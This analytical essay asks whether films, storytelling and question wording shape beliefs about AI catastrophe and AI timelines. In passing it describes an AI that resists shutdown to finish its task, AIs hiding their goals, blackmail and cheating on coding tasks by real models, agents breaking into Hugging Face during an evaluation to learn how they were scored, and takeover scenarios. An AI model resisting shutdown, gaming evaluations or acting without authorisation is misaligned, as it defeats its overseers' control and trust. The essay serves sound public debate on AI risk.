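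Films about killer robots have featured in a dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of these weapons accuse campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, writing for Good Authority, tested whether science fiction affects opposition to the weapons in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen, then asked for their views on autonomous weapons. The other half answered in the reverse order. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Neither the reminder of science fiction nor the phrase had a significant effect on opposition. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that support for a ban stayed the same when the question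 used the campaign's real name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

In Young and Carpenter's experiment, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had just been listing the films. Their opposition may come from whatever made them fans. AI researchers may well watch more science fiction than the public does. Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that it has inspired generations of scientists and engineers while making some ideas seem established whether or not they are valid. If films mainly affect fans, a survey of the general public could miss an effect on the people whose forecasts receive the most attention. The experiment can't show whether films affect forecasts, because no participant estimated a probability.

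Reminding people of films they already know also can't show what they would believe if the films had never existed. A 2018 article from ICDS, an Estonian defence research centre, quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre wondering how the debate would differ if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. No experiment can answer that now, because the comparison group would need to have grown up without them.

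### Headlines about extinction

Recent experiments have used news and public events instead of fiction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

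The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could be chance given how many effects the researchers tested. For these ratings, participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A person could raise their rating because they now thought AI was more powerful, without thinking a catastrophe was more probable. Participants separately rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years, but the article's regression results for those ratings cover only immediate harms.

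Headlines also differ from films in that they report real events. News that scientists have signed a warning about extinction is some evidence of what scientists think, and a reader who hadn't heard of the warning may reasonably change her mind.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the probabilities that 89 people gave for AI existential risk before and after an event at Harvard. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than the average does. The survey had no comparison group, and the audience was unusually worried to begin with. Some people may have heard good arguments, and others may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted.

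None of these experiments showed people a film about a rogue AI and then asked them to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. That would be a fairly direct test of Bostrom's suggestion.

### Is Skynet a charismatic threat?

Even if films don't change how likely people think various AI outcomes are, they may change what people worry about. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) compares Skynet, the military AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films, to the Siberian tiger. The public cares a great deal about saving tigers and very little about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça argue that a superhuman machine similarly attracts more concern than its danger warrants, while climate change attracts too little.

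Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of increased worry about a threat. An "intrinsic" cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report. An "extrinsic" cause is anything else, such as a film with good actors. After the series *The Last of Us* showed a fungus destroying civilization, people began asking whether this could happen, although no fungus of that kind infects any mammal. Agar and Vilaça also borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, people who worry more about Skynet for extrinsic reasons will worry less about something else. Agar and Vilaça fear that the neglected problems are climate change, workers losing their jobs to AI and the environmental damage from the electricity that AI uses.

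Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities justify some extra worry, but they don't estimate how much worry superintelligent AI deserves, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. A film could also bring someone who had been ignoring a real danger closer to the right level of concern. They acknowledge this about *The Day After Tomorrow*, an unrealistic film that made people take climate change more seriously.

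The claim that worries compete is easier to test. Critics in AI policy often argue, similarly, that talk of extinction distracts from bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of such distraction. In their second experiment, headlines about existential threats lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, the ratings rose by 0.11, well within the range expected by chance. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, cites this research to argue that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false.

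The experiments don't quite justify that. Someone filling in a survey can give every danger ten out of ten, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time for debate, so dangers might compete for attention there even if they don't in a questionnaire. The reported results also compare one set of AI risks with another, so we can learn little from them about climate change, Agar and Vilaça's main example.

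The public doesn't seem to worry most about the AI threats that are popular in films, such as Skynet. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated immediate harms as considerably more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public, whereas messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people and measured how concerned they were, not how likely they thought the harms were.

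### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

People who warn about AI often complain when the risk is compared to *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper says that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and calls the idea of robots developing a "deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous. Yudkowsky has complained about journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with a picture of the Terminator. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that both are objecting to something that isn't in the films. In the first film, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back.

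This is close to a technical argument called instrumental convergence, which holds that AIs with very different goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of completing a task if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 90%. An AI that cared only about completing the task would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, even if it hated no one, whether the task was defending a country or calculating digits of pi. AISafety.info also compares the competition that makes Skynet hard to avoid with the rivalry that could push countries or companies to deploy an AI they don't fully trust.

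Skynet's resemblance to the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't make the argument correct. A real AI may care about things other than its task, including its operators' wishes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. Of these, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The survey also found that 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, which suggests that many experts may know Skynet better than the argument. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the percentages may not represent AI experts as a whole.

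Other parts of the films are misleading. An AI could do enormous damage through computer networks or by persuading people to act for it, but the killer androids suggest that the danger lies in robot bodies and that a ban on robot soldiers would remove it. The films also give humans a fair chance of winning the war because, as skluug observes, there would be no film otherwise. An AI far more capable than people might leave them no opportunity to organize a resistance, which would make the real danger "worse than Terminator". Some researchers also expect a slower disaster, in which people come to depend on AI systems that gradually gain control of money, institutions and armies.

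skluug also suggests that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. That makes the stories weak evidence at best, since people write about ghosts too, and they add nothing for someone who already knows the technical argument.

The films could even make people less worried about extinction. Suppose a woman who has never seen them gives a 10% chance that an AI will one day attack humanity and a 60% chance that such an attack would wipe people out, which makes 6% overall. Watching the films makes an attack seem more likely to her, so she raises the first figure to 15%. But she also sees human fighters beat the machines, so she lowers the second to 30%. Her estimate of the chance of extinction falls to 4.5%, even though she now thinks an attack is more likely.

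## Does the case for AI catastrophe get its force from storytelling?

Films may make an AI catastrophe seem more likely to people who have never read an argument for one. Some critics say the arguments themselves persuade people the way stories do. The best known is the psychologist Steven Pinker. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker refused because he thinks such debates reward put-downs more than accuracy, and the two argued in published essays instead.

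### The accusation

Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a passage from AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In the passage, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the few survivors. Pinker then gives Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. Readers may wonder whether the estimates came from the story. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins's (2026) parody of the exchange, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

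In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker describes most doom scenarios as "preposterous", beginning with the AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. In remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains more broadly that these discussions have lost touch with biology, psychology, real AI and everything else outside "the theater of the imagination". He says people start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. An introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his explanation that the villain in these stories comes from people projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of one species of primate, not from intelligence itself.

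If Pinker is right, people who find the case for AI catastrophe convincing are making the same mistake as people in the Linda experiments, because each added assumption makes them more confident when it should make them less confident.

Critics can find plenty of storytelling in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out that nearly every chapter either opens with an allegory or is fiction. One of the book's three parts is the story of an invented AI called Sable. The chapter on why AIs would develop dangerous goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an invented company that trains an AI called Mink. Barnett and colleagues found almost no research on real models in that chapter. They have an interest in the answer because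 they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but readers can check their description against the book.

Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends the parables. He thinks the book gives simple arguments first and then uses many words to make them intuitive, because newcomers find that most useful. This is a reasonable way to write for the public, as long as the arguments are sound without the parables.

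### The argument without a story

One way to find out is to write the argument down with no characters or events. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book, divided the case into five stages, and Harms discussed them with him in his reply. As premises, they are roughly these:

1. People will build AI systems that outperform humans at nearly everything and can pursue goals over long periods.
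2. Ordinary training will leave some of these systems with goals that conflict with human survival or control.
3. Better methods of training won't correct those goals in time.
4. People won't notice the danger and stop the systems.
5. The systems will be able to defeat humanity.

If all five are true, people will die or permanently lose control of their future.

The first premise has the most evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Pinker objects that people who fear AI imagine intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He argues that any real intelligence solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

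Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument needs only a much weaker claim. The claim is that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will overtake people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level. He also cites research suggesting that mental abilities tend to correlate in rats and primates as they do in people. He says the same is true of AI, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

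This reply doesn't depend on a story, and it is convincing about the one premise it addresses. Pinker's point about experiments is a reason to expect a superhuman AI to gain power more slowly, since even a brilliant biologist has to wait for cells to grow, but not a reason to expect machines to stay below the human level. However, a machine could outperform people at everything without wanting to harm them, so the other four premises need their own support.

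To support the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehavior by real models in an online appendix. They include blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, so they count against the book's theory that AIs have "alien" drives. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but the premise doesn't require alien drives, because an AI with the ambitions of a human dictator would be dangerous enough.

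Newer evidence also supports part of this premise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) suggests that this unsettling hack may be one reason warnings about extinction now attract so much attention. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, but the agents did cooperate on a large scale to do something their developers hadn't authorized.

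None of this shows that more capable systems will have goals fatal to people. To argue that they will, Yudkowsky and Soares rely largely on an analogy with evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce a species that enjoys ice cream, and they think the goals that emerge from training an AI will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during her life. Training an AI adjusts every connection in its network directly, so they think upbringing is a better comparison. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

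Harms argues that training rewards whatever the trainers approve of, whether or not it is good. If slaveholders trained an AI on their approval, it would learn to argue for slavery. That would be a moral disaster, but the AI would have learned exactly what its trainers taught it. The example therefore supports the comparison with upbringing better than the comparison with evolution.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that nothing could refute the theory. When current models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained them to seem friendly, so their behavior is weak evidence about their real goals. By the same reasoning, Barnett and colleagues say, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. Both positions are partly right. By Bayes's rule, if a dangerous AI and a safe one would behave equally well today, good behavior leaves the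 odds of danger unchanged. But those odds must then be based on something else, and the book bases them mostly on the analogy with evolution.

The dispute over the third premise is about whether engineers can learn from their mistakes. Barnett and colleagues point out that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist. Once it is strong enough to kill everyone, they say, the methods for controlling it have to work the first time. They compare increasing AI's abilities gradually to raising enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would behave, because dragons don't exist. They also expect a long period in which AIs can resist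 control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft can today, and people can still correct problems.

Here the parable replaces an argument. It assumes that the dragons hide their hostility until they are strong enough to act on it, but whether AIs would do that is the point in dispute. Researchers can look for signs of such concealment in real models, and their findings should count for much more than the parable.

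The evidence for the fifth premise is the weakest, because nobody has seen an AI try to overpower humanity. Sable's story and the biological attack in AI 2027 can help show that a takeover is possible, but not how likely it is. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* allows for a quick takeover or a slow one, in which AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources. In Robbins's account, Pinker thinks people are safer because AI depends on chips and electricity that humans supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. A story about drones hunting survivors doesn't help show which of them is right.

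### Multiplying the steps

Bentham's Bulldog gives the five premises probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, in each case assuming that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

or 2.6%. He considers himself an optimist, but he is still appalled by this figure, which he thinks makes a person likelier to die from an AI with the wrong goals than in a car accident.

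The combined probability depends heavily on how confident one is about each step. Five steps at 50% each give 3%, five at 80% give 33%, and five at 90% give 59%. Few people can tell whether they are 80% or 90% sure of something, yet that difference nearly doubles the result.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each one a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. The 25% is better evidence of a mistake than the 2%. Unlikely things do happen, so the 2% could have been reasonable, but once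 Trump had passed four stages, he was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

Yudkowsky thinks that when people estimate the chance of each step towards disaster, they often fail to take the earlier steps as given. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of five steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who doesn't know which is true would give each step 50% and might multiply these to get 3%. The correct answer is half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.1⁵, or about 30%. It is higher because once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, which raises the chance of the second step from 50% to 82%.

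People can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% estimate covers only AIs that end up with the wrong goals. He separately gives an 8% chance of catastrophe from people misusing an AI that does what they want, which brings the total to a little over 10%. Harms thinks the five stages also omit a gradual loss of control and the damage a single rogue AI could do while most others behaved well.

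People also tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure. Harms shows that this can exaggerate danger as easily as hide it. Suppose someone puts humanity's chance of surviving each of a hundred years at a cautious-sounding 99%. The chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. At 99.9% a year, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 10%.

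Bentham's Bulldog knew of Yudkowsky's warning and replied that it doesn't rule out every argument in stages. People also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Jeff Kaufman makes a similar defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the chance that doctors would one day revive a frozen person, and Yudkowsky had called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, though he admits that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. But businesses regularly estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each step of a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. A former Good Judgment Project forecaster recalled that the project's best forecasters multiplied stages all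 the time.

Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way therefore goes too far. If defenders of a long argument could reject any multiplication of its steps, no number of doubtful steps would count against it. Critics of a multiplication should have to name the step it underestimates or the route it leaves out, as Harms does with misuse. Even that can go wrong, because someone who wants a high total can keep adding routes, just as someone who wants a low one can keep adding stages. Five independent routes at 10% each give a 41% chance that at least one of them happens.

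### Earlier prophecies of doom

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares people who warn about AI to millenarian movements, which expect the imminent end of the world. Such movements are old, he says, but computers make them look objective. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* backed similar fears with a computer simulation called World3. Both forecasts depended on exponential growth, as many AI forecasts do. Recht also draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's argument that putting numbers on risks gives technical experts too much authority and shuts other people out of decisions.

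Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to be wary of forecasts that extend a curve until disaster strikes. It is much harder to learn from failed prophecies of human extinction, because anyone alive to count them will find that none came true, whether the prophets were talking nonsense or describing a real but small risk. Forecasts of smaller disasters are more informative because people survive to score them. Harford suggests that we could learn something about the larger risks of AI from smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives.

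Recht's other argument weakens his comparison with Ehrlich's famine. He calls scenarios like AI 2027 "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they want to build. Nobody was trying to bring about the famine Ehrlich predicted. If the richest companies in the world are trying to build superhuman AI, that makes the first premise more likely to be true. Their plans are much weaker evidence about the later premises, since a company can build such an AI without wanting it to kill anyone.

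Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's method is closer to theology than to science. In their view, it makes untestable claims about immensely powerful beings, explains them through allegory, and offers a choice between salvation and total destruction. But they say it would be unfair to dismiss the two men simply as religious leaders, and they answer their arguments one by one.

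### Does nobody react?

The famine Ehrlich predicted didn't happen, partly because farmers began growing more productive crops. Stefan Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. One of his examples is Karl Marx, who expected a bloody revolution and didn't allow for ruling classes acting to prevent it. Another is the Y2K bug, which programmers spent years fixing before the date when many people expected computers to fail.

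Schubert thinks one cause of the bias is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Stories may make the bias worse. Officials in a disaster film usually have to ignore the scientist, because if they listened there would be no disaster. Someone who learns from such plots that nobody ever listens will overestimate the probability of the fourth premise, that people fail to stop a dangerous AI. Bentham's Bulldog puts that probability at 40%. Raising it to 80% would double his overall estimate, from 2.6% to 5.2%.

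This doesn't mean people always react in time. Many saw the Second World War coming, and fishermen kept emptying some of the world's major fisheries after scientists had warned them. Schubert doesn't claim otherwise, and his examples aren't a representative sample. Measuring the bias would take a large collection of past warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Even then, when hard work prevents a disaster, the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards.

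Sleepwalking is more likely when the danger becomes visible late, or when nobody can act without losing something. Both could be true of AI. A system might hide its goals, and a company that stops to fix a problem may lose its lead to a rival. But people have already begun to react. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that AI companies themselves now suggest coordinating to slow progress, although actually slowing down is much harder than suggesting it.

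The other cause Schubert gives is that people often confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, and people may issue one to prompt action. Harms makes this point about his own side. They predict catastrophe only if someone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, and they hope for a global ban. He dislikes P(doom) partly because it combines the danger of building such a system with the chance that people decide not to build it.

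*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, which builds on Schubert's idea, describes a further difficulty, which is that publishing a forecast can change the risk. Suppose an AI disaster has a 40% chance if nobody forecasts it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough safety work to reduce the real risk by one point. A forecast of 30% would then reduce the risk to 10%, a forecast of 10% would reduce it to 30%, and only a forecast of 20% would be accurate. The essay recommends conditional predictions instead. For example, a forecaster could give one probability of disaster if companies keep their present safety practices and another if governments impose stricter ones.

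### Where a belief comes from

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Someone who learned from a pirate novel that sailors died of scurvy is right, though if the novel is her only source, she has good reason to check. Likewise, the case for AI catastrophe could have come entirely from science fiction and still be correct. Its premises need the same evidence wherever they came from.

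Some critics trace the fear of AI to money instead. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. Alexander replies by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to companies. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. He adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

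This is good evidence against a marketing plot, but it doesn't rule out the influence of fiction. The researchers may have grown up with the same films and novels, in which case their answers aren't independent. Their agreement is evidence of danger only to the extent that fewer of them would be worried if the danger were small.

The origin of an intuition therefore matters most where there is little other evidence. People can check a computer's proof of a theorem, so they needn't discount it because computers also do astonishing things in films. The fifth premise has much less evidence behind it. Suppose a reader gives it 80% after reading the story about Sable, but would have said 40% after reading a plain statement of the same reasons. She has no evidence for the extra 40 points, and removing them halves her estimate of the overall risk. The premise may still be true, and she should raise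 her number again if she finds a better reason.

Pinker's feeling that most of these scenarios are preposterous is also an intuition, and it needs the same check. A plot with secret bioweapons and killer drones sounds like a bad film whether or not the danger is real, so finding it absurd isn't evidence that the danger is small.

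## Do predicted dates for advanced AI follow wishes and wording?

In many stories, help arrives at the last possible moment. Some people hope that advanced AI will save them from death, and skeptics have long suspected them of choosing its arrival date to fit that hope. The "Maes-Garreau law" is the claim that people predict a transforming technology will arrive just within their own lifetimes. If it holds, predicted dates depend more on the forecaster's age than on evidence about AI.

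### Just in time

Kevin Kelly, a writer, named the Maes-Garreau law in a 2007 post on his blog The Technium, *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to download their minds into machines, which they expected to become possible once someone built a superhuman AI. For a 1993 talk, she compared the dates that people had publicly predicted for mind downloading with the years in which they would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the dates matched for every one of them. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

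Maes didn't keep her data, so Kelly gathered predictions of superhuman AI himself. About half of them put its arrival within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. That is poor support for a law about what most people do, especially since any date in the next 70 years would fall within a 30-year-old's assumed lifetime.

Kelly also suggests that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they put the events they can picture within their lifetimes. This cause doesn't depend on wishes, and it resembles Carroll's explanation of why imagining a candidate's victory made it seem more likely.

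Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether predicted dates cluster around the predictor's death. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years before or after the predictor's estimated death. If the gaps were spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would fall in that ten-year window by chance.

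AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test on a later version of the same collection. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for the year of their death, a 30-year-old would predict a 50-year wait and a 60-year-old a 20-year wait, so the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. It might still hold for mind uploading, which would save people from death more directly, but the main evidence for that is Maes's lost chart.

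These tests can't rule out every kind of wishful thinking. If 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds both want to see advanced AI within ten years, they may give the same date, and comparing their ages wouldn't reveal the bias. AI Impacts suggests also checking whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner.

Hope is a poor explanation for early dates from people who dread AI. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, according to Alexander. Yet he co-wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which brings the group's forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers forward to 2027. He might have other wishes that favor an early date, such as to be proved right, but the wish to survive and enjoy the technology can hardly be the main one.

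### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different cluster, of predictions that put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This group included 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The pattern was similar among 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

One popular explanation for forecasts of about twenty years is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem important but comes too late to embarrass her during her current career. She may also just be choosing a round number that means "not soon, but foreseeable". People have said "twenty years" in every decade since 1950, and because those forecasts point to different dates, at most one decade's forecasts can be right.

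Armstrong and Sotala consider the cluster among experts only weak evidence of a preference for such dates. They find it more disturbing that experts and non-experts gave such similar answers, because this suggests that the experts weren't drawing on any special knowledge. The collection may also exaggerate the cluster, because someone who thinks AI is seventy years away has less reason to publish a prediction, and a magazine has less reason to print it.

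### Every task or every job

Surveys reduce that problem by asking many researchers the same questions, whether or not they would have published a prediction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15% of those invited.

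In that round, 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group of 774 estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
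|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates now record past opinion, but the gap between the columns is still informative. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. In 2023 the predicted date for occupations was 69 years later. Each researcher answered only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but two similar groups of experts gave answers that are very hard to reconcile.

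The questions also differed in ways that might matter. Before they considered all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. This is a little like unpacking, except that it brings obstacles to mind. It is also a sensible way to answer, because machines can't do every occupation until they can do the hardest one, so the later date might be more carefully considered.

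Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Suppose a researcher sees a one-in-four chance of a disaster that stops AI research for good. Her overall estimate reaches 50% only at the date by which she is 67% sure AI would have succeeded without the disaster, and that may be many years after the date by which she is 50% sure. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

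Another comparison in the survey is easier to interpret. Half the researchers received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone by then. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years. Someone who sees an even chance of success within 20 years should answer "50%" to one version and "20 years" to the other. But for the milestone covering every task, the 50% point was 34 years away among researchers who received years and 17 among those who received probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had differences in the same direction. Both versions contain the same information about AI, so the difference is an effect of wording.

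Grace and colleagues also tried to estimate a date without asking for one. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered during their time in it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years. This is close to the 24 years researchers gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. However, the projection ignores any acceleration, and doing well in one area of AI isn't the same as doing every human job.

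AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individual researchers disagree. Quoting only the 2047 date, which comes from the question about tasks, leaves out both that disagreement and the answers of the 774 people who responded to the question about occupations.

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

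Researchers' estimates of risk varied less with the wording. In 2023, 47% of one group gave at least a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another group, 51% gave at least that chance to such an outcome being caused by humans' inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The difference is in the same direction as in Tversky and Kahneman's flood question, where people gave a higher probability when the question included an earthquake. But chance could produce a gap of four percentage points between groups of 1,321 and 661 people.

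The newest round is the 2024 survey, whose results appeared in September 2026. Alexander cites it as evidence against the idea of a marketing plot and thinks the figures would probably be higher now.

Members of the public were far more sensitive to how researchers asked the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of global disasters. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of low-probability events and gave their answers as odds. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

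Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first answer is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues note that the public's estimates of existential risk from AI also differed by a factor of nearly a million.

The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. In the discussion below the Institute's announcement, one commenter points out that people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. So the format alone might suggest how large the answer should be. Another commenter suspects the examples had the effect and proposes an experiment to separate the two. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, while the other would see common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

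Neither of the public's answers is very reliable. People who think extinction is barely possible may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero, which makes them look much more worried than they are. If they have just read about very rare events, they may choose a number similar to the odds of those events without thinking about wars, pandemics or AI.

An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expects it to be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect far smaller than a millionfold could still matter a great deal. For example, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. If the odds format and the examples lowered that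 figure a thousandfold, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

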